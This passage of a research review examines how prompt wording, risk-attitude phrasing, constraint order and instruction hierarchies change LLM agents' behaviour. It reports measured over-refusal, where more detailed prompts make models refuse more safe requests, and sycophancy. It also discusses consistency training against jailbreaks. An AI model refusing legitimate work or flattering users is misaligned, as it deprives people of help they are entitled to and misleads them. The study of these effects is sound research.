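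The prompts also varied in how clearly they described the intended behaviour. Vague prompts only named a priority, explicit ones specified when it applied, and the most detailed ones added what to do when in doubt. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed ones, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41). With these average values, a model would refuse about 80% of unsafe requests under the most detailed prompts, up from 75% under vague ones, and about 5.8% of safe requests, up from 4.6%.

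These prompts ask for different behaviour, so they aren't paraphrases, and Gupta and Tanwisuth don't present them as such. Their study doesn't measure how much results vary with wording, but it gives a reason to suspect that paraphrases might also mainly affect caution. If so, a developer who chooses the wording with the fewest violations may end up with an agent that also refuses legitimate work. The evidence is weakest for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt because of the cost. The automatic labels, which covered refusal and several other kinds of response, also matched a human rater's labels for only 69% of the 105 responses the rater checked.

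### Whether more capable models are less sensitive

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the most encouraging evidence on this question in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. In a dataset of 132,000 prompt variants, they found that higher average performance went with lower variance, which they describe as a scaling law.

Some of this relationship may be arithmetic, since the same shift in log-odds changes a success rate less when the rate is already close to 100%. Two models could be equally sensitive in log-odds and still show very different spreads in success rate.

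The ALFWorld results show how much the answer depends on the measure:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3 (24) | 80.7% | 63.8% | 16.9 | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 (14) | 82.1% | 60.1% | 22.0 | 26.8% |
| Phi-4 (14) | 63.9% | 49.0% | 14.9 | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 31.4% | 17.8% | 13.6 | 43.3% |
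| Qwen2.5 (7) | 54.0% | 29.0% | 25.0 | 46.3% |
| GiGPO (7, trained on ALFWorld) | 95.8% | 61.8% | 34.0 | 35.5% |

The larger models look more robust when the loss is measured as a share of each model's original score, but size makes no consistent difference to the number of points lost. Llama-3.1 lost the fewest points only because its score on the standard instructions was already low. GiGPO scored highest on the standard instructions and lost the most points. It had been trained to do chores using one set of phrasings, so its high score overstated how well it would handle other people's wording.

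The insider-trading results don't show a clear trend with model size either. The most sensitive model, Llama-3.3-70B, has almost three times as many parameters as Mistral-Small-3.2, and GPT-OSS-120B was stable while Qwen3-235B wasn't.

A five-day exploratory project in July 2026 tested directly whether more capable models are less affected by wording. It gave 14 models of widely varying capability 26 variations of a few questions testing honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most effects were inconsistent between models and tests, and more capable models weren't reliably less affected. The one exception was hypothetical framing, which made models more sycophantic and affected the less capable ones more. But a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that pattern, and asking a model to imagine a situation arguably changes the request itself,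 not just its wording. The project also ran each variation only four times, so it could have missed a modest trend.

So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that more capable models are less sensitive to paraphrasing. A fairer test would compare models on tasks where they start from similar rates, so that none looks stable only because its rate is close to 0% or 100%. It would also need current models, since most of the agents in these experiments ran on small or older ones.

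### Reducing the sensitivity

One way to reduce sensitivity is to change the text before it reaches the model. The authors of the ALFWorld study wrote a program, BINDIntent, that translates unfamiliar object names back into the environment's own labels. It works in four steps:

1. It picks out the words for objects in the instruction, such as "novel".
2. It compares each of them with the labels that the agent has seen so far, using numerical representations of word meanings, and finds the closest match.
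3. It estimates the probability p that an object the agent hasn't seen yet would be a worse match. With k unopened containers left, the probability that the current match will remain the best is p^k.
4. As this probability rises, the program becomes more likely to replace the word with the label and pass the new instruction to the agent.

If p is 0.9, for example, the probability is only 35% with ten containers left but 81% with two. The program therefore tends to wait until the agent has looked around. It raised GiGPO-7B's success rate with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6% and its overall rate on reworded instructions from 61.8% to 77.4%, without further training. But larger models' success rates fell by 3 to 4 points when the instruction already used the original object names. The program also helps only with names, so it wouldn't help much with a reworded rule.

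Xie and colleagues built an agent that rewrites prompts to include more specialist terms and more explicit instructions. This rewriting cut the variance of performance in code generation by 40.7%, which is equivalent to cutting the standard deviation by about 23%.

The alternative is to train the model to be consistent, as *Position* (2026) recommends. In *consistency training*, a model learns to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. The first records the model's response to a clean prompt, adds an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as a leading question, and trains the model to give the recorded response to the altered version. The second trains the model's internal activations to be the same with and without the cue. Since the model generates its own training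 examples, developers don't need a fixed set of example answers that might go out of date.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two more methods, which compare other parts of the model's internal computation, such as its attention weights. According to the paper, earlier experiments with this kind of training covered only sycophancy and jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into answering harmful requests). The paper extends the approach to four more kinds of failure. Teaching a model to ignore text added to a prompt, such as a leading question or a jailbreak, doesn't guarantee that it will obey a reworded rule.

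Figures for ordinary rewording suggest modest gains in consistency for older models. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work that improved the agreement between a model's answers to differently worded prompts by 14.6% relative to the T0-3B model, on eight of eleven datasets. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A relative gain of that size would raise a kappa of 0.50 to 0.57.

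Other training can make models more consistent as a side effect. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw random values from a distribution described in the prompt, always using the same template, and then tested them on four versions of the prompt. Every model varied less across the versions than it had before training. For four of the larger models, the error score (0 is perfect) differed by at most 0.06 between versions. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, still scored 1.10 on a version written as a JSON specification and 0.53 to 0.73 on the other three. Part of the gain in consistency came from smaller errors overall, which leave less room for variation.

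Template training may carry over to new sentence structures but not to new names for the things a task depends on. That would reconcile this result with the ALFWorld results, where training on fixed templates left agents unable to handle synonyms. The four versions here all kept the name of the distribution and every number, and the ALFWorld agents coped with most rewordings that kept the object names.

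Consistency training has its own risks. If the model's response to the original prompt is wrong, training will spread the error to every other version. Someone also has to choose which prompts count as equivalent. If "avoid risk" and "never take a risk" are paired, the model will learn to ignore a real difference between them.

### From tested wordings to untested ones

A large, repeatable gap in compliance between two good paraphrases shows that an agent is sensitive to wording, but it is much harder to show that an agent isn't, because developers can phrase a specification in countless ways and an experiment tests only a few. Suppose a team draws n wordings at random from all those that people might use, and measures their compliance rates without error. The probability that the compliance rate of another randomly drawn wording falls outside the observed range is 2/(n + 1). This is 50%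 for three wordings, the number in Kozachek and Srivastava's study (an original and two rewordings), and about 5% for 36.

In practice, nobody draws wordings at random. The rewrites in the protection study all came from one model, which probably has habits of phrasing, and people may write in ways it rarely would. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* notes that its result doesn't rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording.

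Finding the cause of a difference requires smaller changes to the wording. A full rewrite of the insider-trading scenario altered names, numbers and sentence structure at once, so the change in violations can't be traced to any one of them. The ALFWorld study showed where the losses came from by varying the object names and the rest of the sentence separately, but it tested only a one-line task. None of these experiments reworded a complete specification, with a goal, a limit, an attitude to risk and a priority statement, and then counted how often an agent with tools complied.

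## Experiments on how goals and risk preferences are worded

"Avoid risk when you choose a supplier" is the vaguest sentence in the purchasing agent's specification, because it doesn't specify how much more to pay for a safer supplier. Economists can measure attitudes to risk numerically, and several teams have used their methods to check whether a prompt produces the attitude it describes.

### Putting a number on a risk attitude

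A lottery is an option with uncertain payoffs and known probabilities. Its expected value is the average payoff, so a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing has an expected value of $5. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount they find just as good as the lottery. For this coin toss, it is $5 for a risk-neutral person, less for a risk-averse person and more for a risk-seeking one.

Experimenters usually infer the certainty equivalent from choices. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered a model either 50 tokens of play money for certain or a 50% chance of n tokens, and raised n from 10 to 180 in steps of 5. The switching point is the value of n at which the model takes the gamble half the time. A risk-neutral model switches at 100. If a model switches at 125, its certainty equivalent is 50 tokens for a gamble with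 an expected value of 62.5, so it gives up a fifth of the expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

Applying this attitude to other amounts takes a utility function, which describes how much each payoff is worth to the agent. With the function u(x) = x^a, the agent is indifferent between the two options when

50^a = ½ × n^a, so n = 50 × 2^(1/a)

Under this function, the ratio between the prize and the certainty equivalent is the same at every scale. Paying $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10 therefore expresses the same attitude as switching at 125 tokens:

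| Attitude | Price paid for a coin toss worth $0 or $10 | Switching point against a sure 50 | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | $4 | 125 | 0.76 |
| Risk-neutral | $5 | 100 | 1 |
| Risk-seeking | $6 | 83 | 1.36 |

A single price doesn't fully determine an agent's attitude to risk. Another common function, u(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), also fits a price of $4 if k is about 0.082. An agent with this function would never give up a sure $50 for a coin toss, even if the prize were $1 million. Its utility can't exceed 1, so a 50% chance of any prize has an expected utility below 0.5, while a sure $50 has a utility of 0.98.

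Different measures can also give different results for the same model. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a 13-item questionnaire from personal finance, and all six scored as average risk-takers. They then fitted utility functions to the models' choices between pairs of lotteries. The best function differed from model to model and predicted between 60% and 94% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. If no function predicts a model's choices well, the model may not have a consistent risk attitude for a prompt to change.

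### "Barely" and "slightly"

Fan and colleagues ran their lottery on Llama-3.3-70B, with 40 simulated agents per condition. Agents with a neutral persona switched to the gamble at a reward of around 125 tokens. Labelling the persona "barely risky" had no effect, but "slightly risky" lowered the switching point to 20 to 25 tokens. This gap is too large to be noise, because it spans about 20 reward levels, each with 40 agents.

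No attitude to risk can justify the second result, which Fan and colleagues describe as extreme risk-seeking. When the prize is 25 tokens, the sure 50 is better whichever way the coin lands. In the table's terms, the agent would be paying $20 for a coin toss that never returns more than $10. Anyone who prefers more tokens to fewer should refuse every gamble with a prize below 50, however much they enjoy risk.

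The names of the options may have contributed. The model had to answer "Safe Option" or "Risky Option", so an agent with a taste for risk could have chosen the second because of its name. The amounts still had some effect, since the model refused the smallest prizes. Neutral names such as A and B would help separate a preference for gambling from a preference for the word "risky".

"Barely" also differs in meaning from "slightly", because barely liking risk means hardly liking it at all, not liking it a little. A competent reader could therefore leave the first agent's behaviour unchanged and make the second a bit bolder, perhaps switching at 90. The direction of both results is reasonable, but the size of the second isn't.

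Activation steering produced more moderate changes. Fan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an added network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. They strengthened two risk-related features, one labelled "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal". Agents began to switch at around 75 tokens with moderate strengthening, and at 65 to 70 with more. These preferences are strong but coherent, equivalent to paying between $6.70 and $7.70 for the $10 coin toss.

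A second steering method was more precise. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell risky choices from safe ones using the model's activations, then used the classifier's learned direction as a steering vector. By adjusting the vector's strength, they could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. The lower end of that range has the same problem as the "slightly risky" prompt, because a model that switches at 30 accepts gambles that can only leave it worse off.

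However, the design of the comparison favoured steering. Fan and colleagues searched for the vector strength that produced each target, but didn't search for wordings in the same way. They also deliberately kept payoffs and numerical thresholds out of the persona texts, which excluded the most precise prompts.

The baseline also varied. In a second set-up, which used the researchers' own servers and free-text answers, the unprompted model seems to have switched near 100 tokens instead of 125. That difference is as large as the gap between risk-averse and risk-neutral in the table.

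### Percentages

A number can be as vague as a degree word if its scale is unclear. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, asked Gemma-2-9B to choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index and US Treasuries (government bonds). They told the model to raise its usual level of risk aversion by 10%, 20% and so on, and recorded its probability of answering "Treasuries", which rose in abrupt jumps. It rose smoothly when the researchers left the prompt unchanged and gradually strengthened a single internal feature associated with caution. Prompting also produced jumps with GPT-5.5, a much newer model, and with smaller steps between percentages.

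It isn't clear what the model should have done. Suppose an agent that switches at 125 tokens is asked to be 20% more risk-averse. The new switching point is 150 if that means a switching point 20% higher, 156 if it means a certainty equivalent 20% lower, and about 132 if it means giving up 20% more of the average payoff. But under any of these readings, a small increase in the percentage should change behaviour only slightly, so abrupt jumps are still a fault.

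Steering is smooth partly because of how the method works. A slightly longer vector changes the activations slightly, whereas "10%" and "20%" are different pieces of text, and the model need not treat one as half of the other. A vector's strength also has no obvious meaning until someone measures the choices it produces.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model to choose between two projects with the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. When the instruction to be more risk-averse was strong enough, the model chose the $7 million project. Strengthening the caution feature never had this effect. The researchers suggest that the prompt also changes unrelated concepts inside the model. In the fund experiment, the largest side effect was about half as large as the change in the risk-aversion features.

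The numbering of the options may be a simpler explanation for these results. Treasuries were option 2, and so was the worse project. In a third test, on whether bond prices fall when interest rates rise, the right answer was option 2, and the model answered incorrectly when told to be less risk-averse. A model that shifted towards option 2 when told to be more risk-averse, and towards option 1 when told to be less so, would give all three results. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns with other prompts, but swapping the two options would test this explanation directly.

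### A coin toss as an anchor

Prompt writers can also define "risk-averse" with an example price. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave each agent one of three example prices for a coin toss. The risk-averse version read "You would only pay $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10", while the neutral version used $5 and the risk-seeking version used $6. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, choosing these older models partly because the models still made mistakes on these tasks.

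In the first task, three agents bid for a prize in a sealed auction. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. This holds for any risk attitude, so none of the anchors should have changed the bids.

Without an anchor, agents bid $2.67 too little on average, for prizes worth up to $49. The risk-averse anchor increased this shortfall to $4.71, and the neutral one reduced it to $1.82. The risk-seeking anchor made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much, but the average size of the error across all four models rose only from $3.20 to $3.49. If each model counts equally in that average, the other three must have moved closer to the right bid. They had been bidding too low, so encouraging higher bids happened to reduce their error.

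The second task was a school-admissions procedure in which each agent ranked four schools. The best strategy is again to rank them in true order of preference, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Agents put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order without an anchor and about 18.8% with the risk-averse anchor. The neutral and risk-seeking anchors also caused more mistakes than no anchor, but fewer than the risk-averse one.

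These results show that a numerical anchor doesn't stop a risk attitude from affecting decisions where it is irrelevant. They don't show whether the anchor conveyed the right attitude, since neither task had a correct response to it. A direct test would offer the agent other lotteries and check whether its prices matched that attitude. All three versions contained a coin toss, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number from that of the label. The risk-averse anchor appeared to worsen bidding, but the effect wasn't significant in a stricter test that treated each of the four models as a single observation.

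### Examples of choices

A developer could show the agent examples of suitable choices instead of describing the attitude. Wang and colleagues generated choices from a target utility function, put up to 40 of them in the context and asked the model to decide new cases in the same way. More examples didn't improve agreement with the target for any model or prompting strategy they tested.

The examples probably contained enough information to do better. The target function itself predicted between 94% and almost 100% of the test choices, so the choices weren't very noisy. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices from the same functions, the better of two training methods produced models that matched the target in 85% to 98% of new cases. On a questionnaire, however, the training changed attitudes to financial risk much more than attitudes to risk in health, ethics or social life.

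Fan and colleagues used a larger model but only six examples, and also had little success. Each example included the reasoning behind the choice, and they varied the share of examples in which the gamble was taken from none to all. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens. Part of the difficulty may be that each example fits many switching points. If someone takes a gamble with a prize of 150, that rules out only switching points above 150.

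The same method did work in another game, where agents had to accept or reject an offered share of 100 tokens. Changing the proportion of examples that showed an offer being accepted moved the lowest offer agents would accept from about 40 tokens to about 10. Examples can therefore convey some preferences, even though they failed to convey risk preferences in both lottery experiments.

### An instruction that matches the default

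Whether a risk instruction has any effect depends on what the agent would have done without it. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude models sell an item in each of 60 auction rounds. Before each round, the agent set a reserve price, the lowest price it would accept. A high reserve price can bring in more money but increases the chance of selling nothing. Compared with agents given no risk instruction, those told to be risk-seeking set higher prices, while those told to be risk-averse set about the same prices.

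Feng and colleagues conclude that the agents are conservative by default, and auction theory supports this. With one bidder, the expected profit from a reserve price is the price times the probability that the bidder values the item at more than that. For the two distributions of bidders' valuations in the experiment, this is highest at prices of about 42 and 63, and adding bidders doesn't change the best price. Without instructions, the models set average prices of 16 to 23. A seller that prices this far below the profit-maximising level is either already cautious or making a mistake that looks like caution.

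In a second task, agents ordered newspapers in each of 30 rounds before knowing the demand. Their default orders were close to the profit-maximising quantity, and the risk-averse instruction reduced them. The same kind of instruction was redundant in the auction, so a developer who tested it only there might conclude that the model had ignored it.

### Personas as specifications

Most of these prompts describe a character instead of giving an order, as in "You are a highly risk-averse investor". Such descriptions push behaviour in the intended direction. On Wang and colleagues' questionnaire, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.6 with a neutral prompt, 42.2 with an aggressive one and 14.7 with a cautious one. The team averaged the results over five phrasings of each tone to cancel out the effects of wording, so these scores don't show how much the results varied between phrasings.

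A persona leaves out most of what an agent needs to know, including which risks matter, how much money to give up to avoid them, and which decisions the attitude applies to. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, the risk-averse persona raised the share of agents' written plans that mentioned risk from 29% to 99%, although risk had no bearing on the best bid. The purchasing agent's specification at least limits its caution to the choice of supplier, but none of these experiments tested whether such a limit stops an attitude from affecting other decisions.

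A persona's description can also contradict its label. For example, a prompt might call an agent risk-averse but tell it to prefer the option with the highest average payoff, which is risk-neutral behaviour. If the agent followed the description, an experimenter scoring it for caution would wrongly count that as a failure to follow the prompt.

Specialists don't agree on what words like "slightly" mean. Wang and colleagues describe one of their target functions as slightly risk-averse. In the usual form of that function, an agent that considers only the prize and not its other wealth would pay 92 cents for the $10 coin toss, and would give up a sure 50 tokens for a coin toss only if the prize were about 545 tokens. Zhu and colleagues' agent, described simply as "risk-averse", would pay $4 for the $10 toss.

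### Rewording the goal

There is less evidence on goals than on risk attitudes. Zhu and colleagues reworded the payoffs in the sealed auction without changing their value. Agents bid $2.67 too little with the original wording, $2.51 too little when the text presented every outcome as a gain, and $3.44 too little when it gave them a starting sum and presented outcomes as losses from it. A bidder who cared only about the final amount would bid the same in all three cases, so the 93-cent difference between the gain and loss wordings is closer to a true wording effect than most results on risk. It is also much smaller than the effect of the risk-averse persona.

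They also paraphrased the payment rule. Instead of saying that the winner pays the second-highest bid, the new text described a "price to win" set by the highest bid from any other player. The average size of the error rose from $3.20 to $3.55, a change that could easily be due to chance. By contrast, telling agents that their bid determined whether they won, not what they paid, reduced the average size of the error to $1.95. Agents could have worked this out from the rules they already had, but the added statement meant they didn't have to.

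Both experiments involved a single decision. Feng and colleagues had agents act as sellers over many rounds, but they changed the goal itself, not just its wording. They showed agents a human seller's first 30 rounds and asked them to complete the remaining 30. Some agents had to copy the person as closely as possible. Others had to maximise profit, using the history only as a reference, and a third group also received an explanation of the optimal strategy.

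The researchers compared the agents' prices with the human's on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Agents told to copy the human scored 0.31 and both profit-maximising groups scored 0.40, but the differences between these three groups weren't statistically significant. Agents that hadn't seen any human data scored 0.62. The history in the context therefore had a larger effect than the stated goal, which suggests that paraphrasing the goal might have had little effect in this task.

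None of these studies paraphrased an open-ended goal like "buy at the lowest total cost" and followed the agent through a long task. The household-chores study came closest, but its goals were short and concrete.

### Words, numbers or examples

None of the three methods (degree words, percentages and examples) has proved a reliable way to specify how much risk an agent should take. Degree words can move an agent toward more or less risk, but the only direct comparison between such words covers two words, one model and one lottery. Percentages produced jumps in both models for which Chen and colleagues report results. Examples failed to convey a risk preference in two experiments, one with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and the other with a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024.

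An anchored price is the most promising of these forms because a developer can check it by offering the agent the same coin toss and others like it. However, its stability is untested. No study here compared all three forms on one task, or tried enough paraphrases of each to estimate how much results vary with its wording.

A developer could also replace the attitude with a rule about the decision, such as "use an unfamiliar supplier only if it is at least 20% cheaper". The unfamiliar supplier's chairs cost $390, 19% less than the familiar supplier's at $480, so the agent should buy from the familiar supplier. The developer could check the order log to see whether it did. But the rule covers only the risk the developer thought of, and doesn't help when two unfamiliar suppliers offer different guarantees.

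## Experiments on the order of instructions and on stated priorities

The purchasing agent's priority statement ends with "the spending limit comes first", although the limit is the second sentence of the specification. The statement determines which rule applies when two conflict, while the order of the sentences determines only which one the model processes earlier. Experimenters can vary the two separately, but several have changed both at once, which makes their results hard to interpret.

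### Listing order without a conflict

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether the order of constraints has an effect when a model could satisfy all of them. They added seven constraints to each of 200 tasks, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. They used ten combinations of constraints per task and arranged each combination in 12 orders, which gave 24,000 prompts.

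The researchers counted how often models followed each type of constraint and treated the types with low rates as hard. They then scored every order by how closely it matched a list with the hardest constraint first:

index = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of constraints, C is the number of pairs in which the harder one comes first, and D is the number in which the easier one does. If a prompt lists a medium constraint, then a hard one, then an easy one, two of the three pairs have the harder constraint first, so the index is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The index is 1 when constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest.

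In single-round use, the model received the task and all seven constraints in one prompt. In multi-round use, it received the task first and then one constraint per message, and Zeng and colleagues scored only its final response. Models generally did best with the hardest constraints first in both settings. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Constraints followed | Single round, easiest first | Single round, hardest first | Multi-round, easiest first | Multi-round, hardest first |
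|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 53.3% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% |
| Length (hardest) | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language of the response | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Opening or closing phrase | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Content, such as a postscript (easiest) | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |

The overall differences are too large to come from the choice of particular orders. Across three sets of orders with the same index, the overall rate varied only from 55.5% to 56.9%.

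Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. In a single prompt, the constraints on language and punctuation gained the most from moving towards the front, while the two easiest types did slightly worse when placed at the back. In multi-round use, early placement hurt constraints that a later rewrite can easily undo. For example, a model can add a postscript when asked, then drop it while revising the text to meet the next constraint. Even the length constraint did better last than first. An agent that acts through tools doesn't keep rewriting one answer, so the multi-round results may not apply to it.

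Even in the best order, with the hardest constraints first, Llama-3-8B satisfied all seven constraints in only 3.5% of single-round responses and 4.0% of multi-round ones.

Later studies disagree about whether a rule's place in the list matters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled lists of 2 to 12 constraints and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variance in compliance. Even a share that small can hide a noticeable difference when the outcome is pass or fail. With five constraints, the correlation between position and compliance was −0.073, which would mean a gap of about 10 percentage points between first and last place if models met about half of the constraints. However, the direction of the effect changed with the length of the list, which is better evidence against a general position effect. Shuffling also mixes hard-first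 and easy-first lists, so the study doesn't test Zeng and colleagues' claim about difficulty.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later constraints more often, while other models behaved differently. In Claude and Gemini, compliance spiked at the 19th constraint and fell abruptly at the 20th. None of the theories of position predicts this pattern, and it may be an accident of the prompts used.

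Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual decisions. *LPG* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text breaks any rule in a policy, giving them each policy with its rules in the original order, reversed and shuffled. The order of the rules doesn't change what the policy forbids, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. Average consistency ranged from 65.7% to 89.1% depending on the model, while accuracy fell by 7.4 points at most. Some verdicts therefore changed from wrong to right, and others from right to wrong.

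### Listing order with a conflict

Order has larger effects when a model can't follow both rules. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built a benchmark of 1,080 small agent tasks with mutually exclusive instructions, for example about which tool to call first or where to save a file. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the tasks from a guide, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers then tested 14 open-weight models (ones anyone can download), most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for 26 configurations. Code checked which instruction each reply followed.

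When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When the same instructions were sent in the same order but in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did, so splitting instructions across messages can change which one is followed more often.

This matters for the purchasing agent, whose specification doesn't rank low cost against avoiding risk. Both instructions are in the system prompt, so one of these models might favour whichever came first. If the user then said that only price mattered, many of the models would favour the user's message instead.

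The first line doesn't always have the advantage. *ConInstruct* (2025) added a conflicting constraint to instructions that already contained several others, and found that the later constraint in the conflicting pair was more likely to win. It used different models and longer lists than the experiments that found a first-line advantage, and no experiment has established which difference matters. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found a first-position advantage in Google's Gemma 4, but its size varied about fivefold with the headings and other wording cues. If the model would otherwise pick each option half the time, the smallest advantage would make it pick the first 54% of the time, and the largest 71%. A developer who relied on listing order to settle conflicts would need to retest its effect after every change to the surrounding text.

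### Priority from message roles

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by message role, as OpenAI's Model Spec does. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes respecting such a hierarchy from ordinary instruction following, because a model can carry out single instructions well and still choose the wrong one when two conflict.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, measured both abilities in six models from 2024. (This is a separate study from the one on social prefixes.) They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. Each constraint in a pair had priority in half of the prompts, which gave 1,200 prompts per condition. They checked the responses with code, which was sensible because *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges often prefer a response that obeys the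 user and breaks the system prompt.

In the basic condition, the priority constraint was in the system prompt, and the user's message contained the task and the other constraint. Only the roles indicated which constraint should win. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the priority constraint in 20.3% of responses and GPT-4o in 47.0%. The other conditions added explicit statements:

| Condition | Location of the two constraints | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
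|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, no conflict | One message | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| Roles only | System prompt and user's message | 20.3% | 47.0% |
| Roles plus "You must always follow this constraint" | System prompt and user's message | 32.6% | 63.8% |
| Priority statement in system prompt, no labels | Both in user's message | 44.3% | 36.6% |
| Priority statement in system prompt, labels | Both in user's message | 76.8% | 71.4% |
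| Priority statement in user's message, labels | Both in user's message | 77.7% | 75.1% |

The rise in compliance from 20.3% to 76.8% for Claude, and from 47.0% to 71.4% for GPT-4o, can't be attributed to the added priority statement alone, because Geng and colleagues also moved the priority constraint out of the system prompt and labelled the two constraints "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2". The fairest comparison is between the two conditions that differ mainly in the labels, where compliance rose by 32.5 points for Claude and 34.8 for GPT-4o. The priority constraint came first in both conditions, so its position can't explain the gain.

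Without labels, the statement was "When constraints conflict, follow the first constraint provided." GPT-4o did worse with it than with roles alone. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), simply stating the hierarchy in the prompt also helped little on IHEval, an earlier benchmark. Labels may help because the model no longer has to work out which sentence the statement refers to. The purchasing agent's specification similarly names the spending limit.

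*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) divides a model's performance when instructions conflict by its performance when they don't. With roles alone, Claude reached 24% of its no-conflict rate and GPT-4o reached 52%. Labels and a priority statement raised these figures to 91% and 79%. The remaining failures could come partly from biases toward one constraint over the other. All six models, for example, favored lowercase text over capitals.

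In the 2026 version of *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues replaced the system and user roles with social cues, such as attributing one constraint to a CEO and the other to an intern. They conclude that these cues influence models more than the roles do. Among responses that satisfied exactly one constraint, GPT-4o-mini followed the CEO's constraint in 70.0%, compared with 47.5% for the system prompt's. For Claude, the figures were 32.4% and 23.6%.

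Claude's result supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The researchers varied both the order of the constraints and which one the CEO requested, so a model that ignored the cue should have scored about 50%. Claude scored 32.4%, which means it followed the intern's constraint more often than the CEO's. The evidence is more consistent for constraints attributed to a majority, which all three models followed in 62% to 78% of such responses.

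### Models trained on an instruction hierarchy

Developers have since trained models to handle these conflicts. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI describe a dataset for reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions of different rank. Training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI measured this itself, and some of the benchmarks resemble the training data, but the result suggests that training can improve on the low scores of 2024.

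Results differ widely between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others the role made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models responded more strongly to the system role. In Llama-3.1-8B, which usually followed the user, activation steering raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, but that test covered only four conflicts.

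Laddha and colleagues found a similar split. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank developers above users. In conflicts where the model followed either a policy in the developer message or a later instruction, the smaller model followed the policy 63% of the time and the larger model 76%. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families followed a policy in the system prompt in 6% to 42% of such conflicts. The training may explain the difference, but the families also use different chat formats. The gpt-oss models sometimes took no action, and counting those replies lowers their rates to 35% and 51%.

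Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy either as a real system message or as a user message labelled as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy took precedence less often as a system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. The drop could come from the neighbouring text rather than the system role, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, so changing the policy's role also changed its position relative to them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the drop didn't appear in any configuration.

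Written priorities work much better in newer models, at least when there are only a few priorities. Laddha and colleagues also numbered the conflicting instructions and told the models that the lower number wins. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, the smallest models obeyed this rule barely more than half the time. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B obeyed it in 98.5% of such replies, and the 122-billion-parameter model in 95.4%, up from 75.7% with reasoning off. This fits the underspecification account, since order can have little effect when a model follows the stated priority 98.5% of the time. But when replies that followed neither instruction count as failures, no model reached 95%.

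Models perform worse when a prompt contains many priority levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 coding and agent tasks with up to 12 priority levels. Instructions carried randomly assigned priority numbers, so their position in the prompt did not indicate their rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%.

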